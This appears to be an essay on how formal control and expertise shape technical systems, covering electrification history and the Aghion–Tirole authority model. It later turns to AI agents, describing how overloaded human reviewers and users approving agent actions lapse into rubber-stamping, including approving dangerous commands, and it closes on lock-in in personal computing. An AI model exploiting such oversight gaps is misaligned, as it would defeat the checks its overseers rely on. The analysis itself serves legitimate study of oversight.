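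The same council failed to reach a deal with the gas company. Three experts, including a past president of the gas industry's association and a well-known critic of utilities, disagreed about the right price. But they all agreed that the city should grade gas by its heat instead of by how brightly it burned, because people increasingly used it for cooking. The aldermen accepted several of the company's demands, but the company also wanted the city to drop its lawsuits. That would have left open whether the city could set gas prices at all, and the aldermen refused. The old standard stayed despite the experts' agreement, so the company had to go on enriching its gas with expensive oil. Platt blames the gas company for refusing to bargain in good faith. Insull, by contrast, conceded the city's right to set prices and got most of what he wanted in return.

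Insull surprised other utility managers by calling for public regulation as early as 1898. He had good financial reasons, since interest made up about 70% of a company's expenses and lenders charged less when a monopoly was legally secure. The likely alternative, city ownership, was also worse for him. Most Chicago voters in these years wanted the city to take over the street railways, and his own companies might have been next. State regulation also suited him better than city regulation, because by 1912 his businesses covered 4,500 square miles, far beyond any council's boundaries. In 1907 a national panel on which he sat recommended state commissions, and Wisconsin and New York created them that year. More than thirty other states, including Illinois, followed within a decade. In Hughes's account, utility owners accepted regulation in return for a monopoly over a large area. They gave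 up the final say over prices but had a large part in designing the commissions that took it over.

### Reverse salients and momentum

Hughes took the term *reverse salient* from military history, where it means a stretch of the front line that has fallen behind the rest. In a technical system, it is the lagging component that holds back the others. For Chicago's first power stations, it was distribution. They sent out direct current at low voltage, which lost about a quarter of the energy and made it uneconomic to serve anyone more than a mile and a half away. Alternating current could travel much further because transformers could raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again at the other end. A machine called the rotary converter then turned it into direct current for the older districts. Companies could therefore join the two systems without scrapping the first, and the steam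 engine became the next reverse salient.

Engineers and investors concentrate on such bottlenecks, which helps explain why several inventors often solve the same problem at the same time. But a bottleneck may also be legal, like London's patchwork of supply areas, which no inventor could fix.

Once a system has grown large, changing its direction becomes steadily harder, because factories make parts for it, engineers build careers on it and banks have lent against it. Hughes calls this *technological momentum*. The Bavarian engineer Oskar von Miller warned legislators about it before the First World War. He said that every new local supplier was investing in its own voltage and frequency, and that soon nobody would be able to join their systems together. Staff were becoming attached to the equipment they knew, and local politicians liked having a system of their own.

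Momentum differs from determinism because people create it through their earlier choices, and other people can overcome it if they are willing to make the effort. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* argues that an established technology constrains what people can do next without dictating it. How hard it is to change course depends on the system. Governments tried to redirect several mature systems between the wars.

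### Britain builds a grid

By the First World War Britain had some 600 independent power stations, according to *The UK generation, transmission and distribution system*. In 1916 the public got its electricity from 230 companies and 327 local authorities. Merz drafted a wartime report that called for a national system, and Parliament responded in 1919 with an Act that set up electricity commissioners. The commissioners could do little more than urge suppliers to cooperate, and few did.

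A second Act, in 1926, created the Central Electricity Board and gave it the power and the money to build a national network. The plan was to connect 126 of the largest and most efficient stations by high-voltage lines, close the others and run everything at 50 cycles a second. The chosen stations kept their owners, but the Board told them how much to generate, bought the electricity and sold it back to local suppliers. Most of the network was working by the mid-1930s.

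The Acts of 1919 and 1926 offer one of the better tests in the history of electricity of whether capability or formal control matters more. Merz advised the government before both Acts and gave it much the same advice. Know-how changed little between them, but the legal powers changed a lot, and only the second Act produced a grid. The test is imperfect because unemployment and the example of other countries had also made politicians keener on a grid by 1926. Merz's firm had also forecast that generation would cost 42% less in 1932 than in 1925, though its engineers wanted the scheme built.

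The hardest case was Merz's own system around Newcastle, which ran at 40 cycles a second while most of the rest of the country ran at 50. Joining the grid meant replacing or rebuilding equipment throughout an industrial region whose supply already worked well. The government had expected frequency conversion to cost £10.5 million for the whole country, but by 1930 the estimate for the north-east alone was £9 million. Local industry objected, and a member of Merz's firm advised the Board not to go ahead. The Board went ahead after the government agreed to pay several million pounds from funds for relieving unemployment. A public body with legal powers was able to change the country's most technically advanced system against the advice of people who had built it, but only with money made available because of the depression.

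The Act also left many suppliers in place. More than 500 companies and local authorities were still selling electricity to the public when the government nationalised the industry in 1948.

Historians disagree about why the government wanted the grid. Hughes and the British historian Leslie Hannah stress cheaper electricity. Coleman (2019), in *Security of Supply*, argues that the overriding aim was to protect the supply from air attack, sabotage and accident, even where that made the system less efficient. If Coleman is right, the government's priorities shaped the grid more than the engineers' economic case suggests.

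### American owners and American farms

In the United States the main fight was over ownership. By the early 1930s a few *holding companies*, whose business was owning shares in other companies, controlled most of the private electricity industry. Holding companies often controlled other holding companies. If half the shares are enough to control a company, an investor with $1 million can control a $2 million holding company, and through it one worth $4 million, then one worth $8 million, and finally a power company worth $16 million. Insull built such a structure in the 1920s, and it collapsed in 1932.

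The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 let the federal government break these groups up. With some exceptions, each group could keep only power companies in one region that it could run as a single connected system. The industry fought the Act in the courts until 1946 and lost. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. The power stations and lines mostly stayed where they were but had different owners. Congress had in effect adopted the engineers' idea of a connected regional system and made ownership match. It repealed the Act in 2005.

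A second American reform changed who got electricity. In 1932 about 10% of farms had it, against 70% of urban households, according to Caslon Analytics' *Communications Revolutions*. Companies had the technology to wire farms, but they could make more money in towns, because rural lines had to run for miles to reach a handful of customers who each used little electricity. In 1935 President Roosevelt set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which lent money at low interest, mainly to cooperatives that farmers formed. Its engineers also made lines cheaper per mile by using simpler, standard designs. About a third of farms had electricity by 1940 and more than three-quarters by 1950.

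The agency was not responsible for all of that rise. Farm incomes recovered in the same years, and private companies extended their own lines, partly to keep the cooperatives out. But farms had gone without electricity for half a century under the old arrangements, and the speed of the change after 1935 is hard to explain without public loans. The cooperatives used the same kind of current and wires as the private companies, and often bought their power from them.

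### The Soviet plan

The Soviet government had far more formal control over electricity than Congress or Parliament had. It owned the power stations and decided what they would charge and whom they would supply. By 1920, war and revolution had cut production to about a quarter of its level before the First World War. That year the government adopted GOELRO, a plan to build thirty regional power stations within ten to fifteen years. The stations were to raise output to 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, more than four times the prewar level.

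The government lacked equipment and the foreign currency to buy it. Progress was slow for most of the 1920s. According to official figures, output passed the target in the early 1930s, after the state had put enormous resources into heavy industry. Even then, the government relied on foreign capability for its showpiece, the Dnieper dam, which opened in 1932 with American turbines and an American engineer as its chief consultant.

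In the Soviet Union, control of the power system determined who got electricity. Factories came first, and although Lenin had promised to electrify the whole country, most villages still had no electricity when Germany invaded in 1941. Rural America was well ahead by then under private companies, cooperatives and federal loans, though the United States was also much richer. The comparison still suggests that formal control matters a great deal in deciding who is served first but does little to get everyone served without copper and turbines.

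### What the law could change

Systems under all these governments moved towards large stations, alternating current and long-distance connections between stations. This similarity does not strongly support the view that technology fixes the form, because countries that copy each other will end up alike even if another design would have worked. Rathenau started with Edison's patents, Insull studied European turbines before ordering his own, and the Soviet Union bought from America. A few manufacturers also sold similar equipment everywhere.

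Copying is probably only part of the explanation. Around 1900 nobody had a cheap way to raise and lower the voltage of direct current, so any country that wanted to send power a long way had its own reason to choose alternating current. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* suggests that direct current might have won with the right breakthroughs, which is possible, but those breakthroughs did not come for decades. This evidence fits well with the moderate version of the second premise, in which the technology rules out most designs and leaves a few.

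The price of electricity, the ownership of the system and the households it reached varied much more, and each changed when laws changed. The cities also differed in other ways. Chicago grew from 500,000 people in 1880 to more than two million in 1910, so companies could wire many districts as they were built, and Illinois coal was cheap. A city that had invested heavily in gas lighting had more to lose from electricity. Some accounts blame London's patchwork for holding back its industry, but the cause could run the other way, since more large factories would have given the city's suppliers a better load factor. Comparing Britain before and after 1926 gives stronger evidence than comparing the three cities, because the country and most of the engineers stayed the same.

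Hughes also judged the three cities as an engineer would, counting a large and orderly system as a success. London's local authorities wanted to keep control of their own supply, and they largely did for more than twenty years after Merz's bill. They greatly influenced what London built, though this made the city's electricity supply less efficient.

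## Why people with the right to decide follow those who know more

The third premise of the argument for capability is that people with the right to decide defer to those who know more. Chicago had to rely on Insull's figures when it regulated his rates, but Britain's Central Electricity Board went against expert advice when it changed the frequency in the north-east. An economic model helps explain why some people with the right to decide follow advice and others ignore it.

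### What an owner can decide

Contracts leave many decisions open. A lease on a steam-powered workshop might have fixed the rent and the engine's hours but not covered electric motors. If the tenant then wanted to take down the line shaft, someone had to decide whether he could. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and Hart and John Moore (1990), argued that owning an asset means having the right to make any decision about its use that the contract leaves open. If a lease could cover every possibility, it would matter much less who owned the building.

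On this view, influence follows formal control. The owner can refuse any use that the contract doesn't guarantee, so everyone else has to bargain with her. A tenant may even decide not to buy machines that fit only one building, because the landlord could demand a higher rent once the machines are installed.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, ask whether the person who has the right to decide, through ownership or a contract, actually makes the decision. They observe that a country's president really controls only a small number of the decisions made in the executive branch. A person with the right to decide can always overrule a subordinate, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

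### A model of deference

In their model, a *principal* has the right to decide, and an *agent* investigates and makes suggestions. They can carry out one of several projects or do nothing. At first all the projects look the same to both, and some are so bad that neither would choose one at random. Each can make an effort to learn what the projects are worth, which reveals either everything or nothing.

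- *E* is the probability that the principal learns what the projects are worth, and *e* is the probability that the agent does.
- *B* is the principal's profit from the project that is best for her. *b* is the agent's benefit from the project that is best for him, which might come from easier work or a better career.
- *α* is the share of *B* that the principal can expect from the agent's favourite project, and *β* is the share of *b* that the agent can expect from hers. These measure *congruence*, and both are above 0 and at most 1.
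- *g*ₚ(*E*) and *g*ₐ(*e*) are what their efforts cost them.

If the principal learns the projects' value, she picks her favourite. If only the agent learns it, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because she expects *αB* from it and nothing from doing nothing. If neither learns anything, they do nothing. On average they receive:

Principal: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*ₚ(*E*)

Agent: *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*ₐ(*e*)

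The agent has real authority when he is informed and she isn't, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

The principal and the agent each make more effort until the benefit of a little more would only equal the added burden. The principal stops where (1 − *αe*)*B* equals the added burden of her effort, and the agent stops where (1 − *E*)*b* equals the added burden of his. She therefore checks less when he is likely to find something that is good for her, and he works harder when she is less likely to overrule him.

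As an example, let *B* and *b* equal 1 and *α* equal 0.5. Suppose the principal's cost of effort is *c*ₚ*E*²/2 and the agent's is *c*ₐ*e*²/2. These quadratic costs simplify the paper's assumptions, under which the cost of extra effort grows without limit as either party approaches certainty. The two conditions then become *E* = (1 − 0.5*e*)/*c*ₚ and *e* = (1 − *E*)/*c*ₐ.

| Case | *E* | *e* | Agent's real authority | Principal's payoff |
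|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (*c*ₚ = 2, *c*ₐ = 1) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Overloaded principal (*c*ₚ = 4) | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| More capable agent (*c*ₐ = 0.8) | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The principal has the right to overrule the agent in all three cases. The agent's real authority rises from 0.44 to 0.73 when checking takes the principal twice as much work, and to 0.66 when investigating takes the agent 20% less work.

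The principal also gains in both cases. She does slightly better even when her own costs double, because an agent who expects less interference works harder. This gain depends on how closely their interests match. With *α* at 0.1, the same doubling cuts her payoff from 0.28 to 0.18.

### When deference is costly

In the simplest version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, and *α* is the chance that the principal and the agent prefer the same one. With the starting costs and *α* at 0.5, the principal approves a project she wouldn't have chosen in 22% of cases. If *α* is 0.9, she hardly checks and the agent's real authority rises to 0.83, yet she approves a project she wouldn't have chosen in only 8% of cases. If *α* is 0.1, she checks much more and his real authority falls to 0.28, but she approves a project she wouldn't have chosen in 25% of cases.

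An agent can therefore make most of the decisions without doing the principal much harm. The agent still influences those decisions, because the principal would have approved a different option if the agent had recommended it.

The danger is that she may misjudge him. Aghion and Tirole assume that both people know how congruent their interests are. Suppose instead that she believes *α* is 0.9 when it is 0.1, and that he knows how little she will check. In 74% of cases, she then approves a project she wouldn't have chosen. Her mistake is also hard to discover, because she has stopped looking at the projects.

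A principal who knows little about the projects still has some ways to protect herself. She can recruit and train agents who want what she wants, or make rules that limit what they may do. If an agent can prove what he has found, she can refuse to approve any project until he shows that it isn't harmful. If she expects the project he prefers to harm her on average, she can reject it without knowing anything else.

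The agent may prefer to keep the principal uninformed. He gains from her learning more only if *β*, the share of his full benefit that he can expect from her favourite project, is greater than *e*, his chance of getting his own favourite. In the starting example *e* is 0.67, so an agent with a *β* of 0.5 would keep quiet about anything that made her checking easier. Aghion and Tirole point out that he would have no reason to keep quiet if the decision were formally his, because she could no longer overrule him. A principal who keeps the right to decide can therefore end up less well informed.

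### Overload, urgency and several superiors

A principal with more agents has less time for each of them. With the quadratic costs used above, doubling the number of agents has the same effect as doubling *c*ₚ, so each agent's real authority rises from 0.44 to 0.73. Aghion and Tirole argue that a well-run firm is always overloaded. It should keep hiring past the point where another employee would cover his own cost if everyone else worked as before, because people work harder when a busy boss leaves them alone. They wouldn't believe a boss with spare time who promised not to interfere.

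Urgent decisions also get less checking. Suppose a product will sell for a limited number of weeks before a better one replaces it, and the agent has already proposed a version. The principal can launch it now and expect to earn 0.5*B* a week, or keep looking for her own favourite, which would earn *B* a week. Each week of looking gives her about a one-in-ten chance of finding it. That week costs her 0.5*B* and brings an average gain of 0.05*B* for each week the product has left, so looking stops being worthwhile when ten weeks remain. If the product will sell for thirty weeks, she looks for up to twenty. If it will sell for ten weeks or less, she approves the agent's version without looking.

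Having several superiors can weaken control as well. If two equal owners share the profit in the starting example, each checks less, because half the gain from her checking goes to the other. The chance that at least one of them is informed falls from 33% to 25%, and the agent's real authority rises from 0.44 to 0.56. But two owners will catch more than one if each can check a little with almost no effort but finds it very hard to check more. Superiors who want different things may veto more of the agent's proposals, or he may play them off against each other.

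Some apparent deference is deliberate. A boss with many subordinates may build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters by approving small decisions that she knows she would have made differently. Bonuses tied to profit also increase a subordinate's real authority, because they make him work harder and give his boss less reason to check. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where head office paid little attention to the managers of mature businesses and controlled them through budgets and bonuses. Head office was much more involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where performance was harder to measure.

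### Giving the decision to an AI

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, add an AI to this model. The AI investigates projects in the principal's place and finds her favourite with probability *E*, without effort. The agent is still a person with his own preferences, such as a lorry driver who would like to go through a friend's town for lunch. The principal must choose whether the AI or the person makes the final decision.

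The driver's effort is valuable because he might notice roadworks that the AI misses. But he makes less effort as the AI improves, because what he notices matters less often. Athey and colleagues call this falling "asleep at the wheel". He works harder if he has the final say, though even then he can fall back on a good AI.

A mediocre AI can therefore leave the principal worse off than no AI. Suppose *B* and *b* are 1, *α* and *β* are 0.8, and the person's effort costs *e*²/2. Without an AI, the person always investigates fully and the principal gets 0.8. If she adds an AI that finds the best project 40% of the time and gives it the final say, his effort drops from 1 to 0.6 and she gets only 0.69. If she leaves the final say with him, she gets 0.67. The AI makes her better off only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time.

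For this reason, a company might sensibly use a less reliable AI than it could afford, or one whose suggestions its staff dislike, so that they keep doing their own work. These results depend on how much less effort people make when the AI improves. If they work just as hard as before, a better AI always helps, and a nearly perfect AI should decide alone.

The AI in this model has no aims of its own and has authority only if the principal grants it, and everyone knows how reliable it is. The model therefore can't show whether AI systems could gain influence for themselves, but it does predict that people will put less effort into their own judgement as AI gets better.

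### Reviewing what AI writes

Software companies offer some of the best evidence on why decision-makers follow those who know more, because they record who proposed each change to their code and who approved it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within a year, measured by the number of *pull requests*. These are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product.

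The order had little direct effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they began using AI, then kept growing with use. By April 2026 the average active developer proposed 44 changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all changes as written by AI.

The number of changes had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

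This looks much like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal. It is less clear that the reviewers deferred to superior knowledge. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. The AI-labelled changes also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to approval. The reviewers seem to have been short of time for all changes, and they don't seem to have trusted AI's work more than their colleagues'.

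Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Its managers thus formally gave up decisions that busy reviewers had already stopped examining closely.

The lighter checking did no obvious damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, which suggests that the AI's work mostly suited the company. But counting reversals can miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was keen on AI and did not limit staff spending on it. Its developers chose when to start using AI. Similar pressure exists at Anthropic, where human code review has become the bottleneck as AI writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

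### Approving what an agent does

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked its users by default to approve each action. They approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe and routine, and a careful user would have approved those too, so the figure alone doesn't show that users had given up control.

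An experiment gives a better idea of how closely people check requests. A research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

The model implies that people will stop checking an agent whose proposals are nearly always good. But it also assumes that the agent's favourite project is worth having on average, which isn't true of a dangerous command. People who save time by approving hundreds of harmless requests without checking them may then approve a disastrous one.

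Anthropic published these results to support replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. Still, the programmer Simon Willison, who wanted more independent evidence for some of Anthropic's other security claims, found this one easy to believe. Willison (2026) wrote that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe.

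Users were much more likely to reject the agent's proposal when it was a plan for a whole piece of work, and they turned down 39% of plans. Aghion and Tirole's theory offers a reason, as it predicts that people will keep the decisions that matter most to them and those where they trust the agent least. A plan is also quicker to check than the hundreds of commands that carry it out. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes reviewing every command as a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run at once.

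Counting rejections also misses the proposals that were never made. Aghion and Tirole noticed that a human subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him may never make the proposal. A low rejection rate can therefore mean either that the boss has no control or that she has so much that nobody proposes anything she would dislike.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Their most common reason was to correct it or give it technical information it lacked. Aghion and Tirole call this arrangement *contingent delegation*. The agent can start without permission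 and the principal can step in later, though doing so has a downside. This works only if the principal is still watching and can undo what the agent has done.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This drop in interventions is what the model predicts for a more capable agent. In software that other companies built on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes it less practical to approve each one.

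### What people still decide

Most of these figures concern how an agent carries out a task, but people have kept more control over what the task is. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model classified the decisions in the transcripts. By its classification, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and when the work was finished, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change.

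OpenAI has described a similar division in its own research. In September 2026 it announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the system's successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Fortune (2026) describes the four to eight hours as the time the agents took, which would be a different set of tasks. Neither account makes clear whether people were correcting the agents' judgement or fixing a technical fault.

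OpenAI says its staff still choose research priorities, judge results and decide whether to deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the work they handed to agents. But Fortune reports that some OpenAI teams have stopped holding sessions to help researchers with technical problems, because agents now handle many of those problems. If researchers understand less of the technical work as a result, they may find it harder to judge the agents' output.

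People who plan work and leave its execution to others don't always keep control of the outcome. Insull's company decided how to divide costs among its customers, which looked like a technical choice but determined how much each customer paid. An agent that decides how to build something may likewise settle questions its user never thought to ask. Anthropic's classifier counted decisions without measuring how much each one mattered, so the 70% could overstate or understate people's control.

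The same study gives some evidence that people who delegate a lot haven't simply given way to a system that knows more. Each instruction from an expert in the subject led to about twelve actions by the agent, compared with about five for a novice. If people delegated only out of ignorance, novices should have delegated more. Experience also went with success, as shown by firm evidence such as passing tests. Novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, and users with at least intermediate knowledge in 28 to 33%. The comparison allowed for differences in the type of work and its estimated value. The AI model rated expertise from the same transcripts, partly by how precisely people gave instructions, so it may have rated some users as experts because their sessions were going well. But if the gap is even partly real, the user's knowledge still affects what gets built, although the agent makes four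 out of five decisions about how to build it.

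## Who gained influence from the computer

The fourth premise of the argument for capability is that a reorganisation becomes too hard to reverse. Personal computers seem to support this. IBM launched its first one in 1981 with a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft, and most desktop computers still use successors of both. But the design lasted much longer than the influence of IBM, which chose those two products and left the personal computer business in 2005.

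### How a choice becomes hard to reverse

Old equipment often survives because its owner has already paid for it, as in the factories that kept their line shafts, but only until it wears out. In *Path Dependence*, Puffert uses railway gauge, the distance between the rails, to describe two longer-lasting causes of persistence. George Stephenson built early railways to a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because he knew it from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. His track and wagons are long gone, but a railway's new track has to fit its existing wheels, and its new wheels have to fit the existing track. Neighbouring railways also gain from sharing a gauge, because trains can run straight through from one to the other. More than half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's gauge, although most engineers would have preferred a wider one.

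The gain from sharing a gauge is an example of *increasing returns to adoption*, which means that a technology becomes more valuable to the next user as more people use it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur built a simple model of how this leads to lock-in. The model has two technologies, A and B. Half of the adopters prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes one permanent choice.

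Take an adopter who prefers B. Let *a* and *b* be what the technologies are worth to her before she considers anyone else, and let *s* be the value that each earlier adopter adds. If *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ people have already chosen A and B, she chooses A when *a* + *sn*ₐ is greater than *b* + *sn*ᵦ. As *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* shows, this happens when

*n*ₐ − *n*ᵦ > (*b* − *a*) ÷ *s*

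If an adopter's preference for B is worth 10 and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value, she switches to A once A leads by more than 10 adopters.

Suppose that people who prefer A feel as strongly as those who prefer B, and that anyone who finds the two exactly equal follows their own taste. Each new adopter is then equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one, until one technology leads by 11. After that, everybody chooses the leader. Starting from a tie, reaching that lead takes 121 adopters on average, and each technology is equally likely to win. If A leads by *x*, its chance of winning is (11 + *x*)/22, so a lead of only five raises it to 73%.

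A government that prefers B can change the result cheaply at the start. If it cannot tell the two kinds of adopter apart, it has to offer every adopter enough to persuade one who prefers A. In whole units, that means a subsidy of 11 for the first adopter, 10 for the second and so on, or 66 in total, after which B wins without help. If the government waits until A leads by 100, it has to start at 111 and spend 6,216. In an earlier version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) warned that small subsidies will not revive a technology that has fallen far behind. But he also noted that a government acting early may not know which technology will turn out better.

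A large early buyer can have the same effect unintentionally. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) argues that light-water reactors came to dominate civilian nuclear power largely because the US Navy had developed them for submarines. By the time rival designs were ready, light water was too far ahead, even though many considered it inferior. The Navy's right to choose its own submarine engines thus gave it influence over power stations it did not own.

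Arthur assumed that both technologies were open to everyone and that nobody owned or promoted them. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that an owner with foresight could prevent a bad outcome. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 to the first adopter and B only 4, but B improves faster. After 90 adoptions, B would be worth 31, compared with 19 for A after the same number. Without intervention, everyone chooses A. An owner of B could pay the first twenty adopters about 63 in total to choose it, and recover the money from later ones. Puffert replies that people often cannot know early on which technology will improve faster. Both points are reasonable, and Liebowitz and Margolis's objection makes ownership more important, because an owner has the motive and the means to steer adoption.

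The best-known case of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, had no such owner. Paul David argued that QWERTY won because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first, and that a better arrangement, the Dvorak keyboard, could not displace it later. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the experiments behind Dvorak's reputation were dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Either way, people found the layout hard to change, but nobody gained much influence from that, because no typewriter company could use QWERTY to tell the others what to build.

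### Chokepoints in the IBM PC

A company can gain influence from lock-in only if it controls a *chokepoint*, a component or permission that others need and cannot soon replace. The personal computer had several possible chokepoints, and IBM misjudged which of them would last.

In the early 1980s, most microcomputers could not run each other's software. By the end of the decade, nearly all of them were compatible with IBM's, as *The IBM PC, Part 1* (2026) describes. IBM had bought standard parts to get its machine to market quickly. It let Microsoft sell the operating system to other companies as MS-DOS, and Microsoft licensed it to more than 70 within a year, according to doc.surf's *Influence of the IBM PC on the personal computer market*. Other manufacturers soon designed their computers to use Microsoft's operating system and Intel's processors. Even Texas Instruments, which made its own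 16-bit processor, used Intel's in its new computer.

IBM did own the *BIOS*, a small program stored on a chip that let the operating system work with the hardware. A rival needed a close equivalent. The Hyperion, a portable that went on sale before Compaq's first computer, could not run all of the PC's programs, and the Computer History Museum gives this as one reason it failed.

IBM held the copyright in the BIOS, but copyright protects only a program's code, so others were free to write different code that did the same job. Compaq spent about $1 million on its own version, according to This Day in Tech History's *Attack of the Clones*, and announced a compatible computer in November 1982, fifteen months after IBM's. Compaq kept its BIOS to itself, but a software company called Phoenix then made one for other companies to use. Phoenix's engineers wrote a specification from public documents,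 and a programmer wrote the code from that specification alone. From 1984 companies such as Hewlett-Packard could license the result for $290,000, as Hackaday's *Clone Wars* (2026) recounts. Eagle, which had copied IBM's code, had to replace it after IBM sued.

Microsoft's position was more durable. In 1980 it had little operating-system business, and it bought the program that became MS-DOS from a small firm in Seattle. IBM had far more engineers and decades more experience, but Microsoft had the copyright, a contract that let it sell to IBM's competitors, and a growing number of programs that ran only on its system. Reproducing everything those programs relied on was much harder than rewriting the BIOS, though Digital Research managed it well enough to sell a compatible system from 1988. Until the US government made it stop in 1994, Microsoft charged many PC makers for every computer they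 shipped, whether or not it contained MS-DOS, so a manufacturer that chose Digital Research's system paid for both.

Intel's hold on the supply of its processors also depended on licensing. In the early years it let another chipmaker, AMD, produce its designs, partly because IBM wanted a second supplier. Intel then refused to share the design of its 386 processor, which it launched in 1985. AMD didn't sell its own version until 1991, and the two companies were in a legal dispute for much of that time. AMD's engineers eventually showed they could make the chip, but for more than five years almost every manufacturer that wanted one had to buy it from Intel.

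IBM tried to regain control in 1987. Its new PS/2 computers used a different, patented way of connecting expansion cards, and other manufacturers would have to pay royalties to copy it. Compaq had already beaten IBM to market with a 386 computer. Edwards describes in *The Man Who Beat IBM* how Compaq's chief executive, Rod Canion, responded to the new design by creating an open standard and sharing it with his competitors. Nobody yet depended on IBM's design, and customers could keep their old expansion cards if they bought from Compaq or its allies. IBM's legal right to the design did not make it the standard.

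### What the courts changed at Microsoft

By the late 1990s Windows, the successor to MS-DOS, ran on more than nine in ten PCs with Intel-compatible processors. Programmers wrote for Windows because it had the most users, and people bought it because it had the most programs. Netscape's web browser threatened this advantage, because a program written for the browser might run on any operating system. Microsoft gave away its own browser, built it into Windows, and used its licences to stop PC makers from removing it.

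The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998. Microsoft argued in part that its copyright in Windows allowed it to set these terms. In 2001 the appeals court compared this to saying that a person can't be liable for what he does with a baseball bat because the bat is his. The judges agreed that Microsoft had broken the law to protect its monopoly, but they overturned the trial judge's order to split it into two companies, one for operating systems and one for everything else.

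The settlement that a new judge approved in 2002 kept Microsoft as one company. PC makers could now hide its browser and promote a rival's without fear of retaliation, and the twenty largest bought Windows from a single price list. Microsoft also had to disclose the technical details other companies needed to make their software work with Windows. Microsoft documented some of these so slowly that the court extended its supervision of the company until 2011.

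People still disagree about how much the settlement achieved. Critics point out that it came too late for Netscape, which had agreed to sell itself to AOL in 1998, and that by 2002 about nine in ten people used Microsoft's browser. A European case gives them some support. In 2004 the European Commission made Microsoft offer a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft sold it at the same price as the full version, and hardly anybody bought it.

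Defenders reply that Microsoft, under supervision, did not dare to treat Google as it had treated Netscape. That is plausible but difficult to check, since the evidence would be things Microsoft didn't do. Its share of browser use did fall below half in about a decade, but better browsers might have caused that without a court's intervention. Windows kept its place on the desktop, where users remained locked in. Microsoft's influence shrank mainly because people began to do much of their computing on phones, where they had no old Windows programs to keep.

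### What happened when AT&T lost its patents

An earlier case better shows what a legal right is worth. In 1949 the US government sued AT&T, the telephone company known as the Bell System. AT&T controlled 98% of the country's long-distance facilities and 85% of the local ones. Its local companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, another part of the group. AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, employed about 1% of American scientists and engineers. The government wanted to split Western Electric from AT&T and divide it into three competing companies.

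The government got much less than it had sought. The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs for military research and lobbied hard to keep AT&T's companies together. The attorney general asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and in 1954 AT&T offered to license its patents. The *consent decree*, a settlement with the force of a court order, followed in January 1956. AT&T had to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications, but it kept Western Electric. Its capability had thus helped it keep the formal rights it cared about most.

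The decree freed 7,820 patents, 1.3% of all those in force in the United States. Before it, licensees had paid AT&T 1 to 6% of their net sales. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) counted citations to measure how much other inventors then built on the patents. A new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on, even if they are free to use. The study matched each Bell patent from before the lawsuit with other owners' patents from the same year and technical field that had received the same number of citations by 1949. It found matches for 4,533 Bell patents among 70,180 others.

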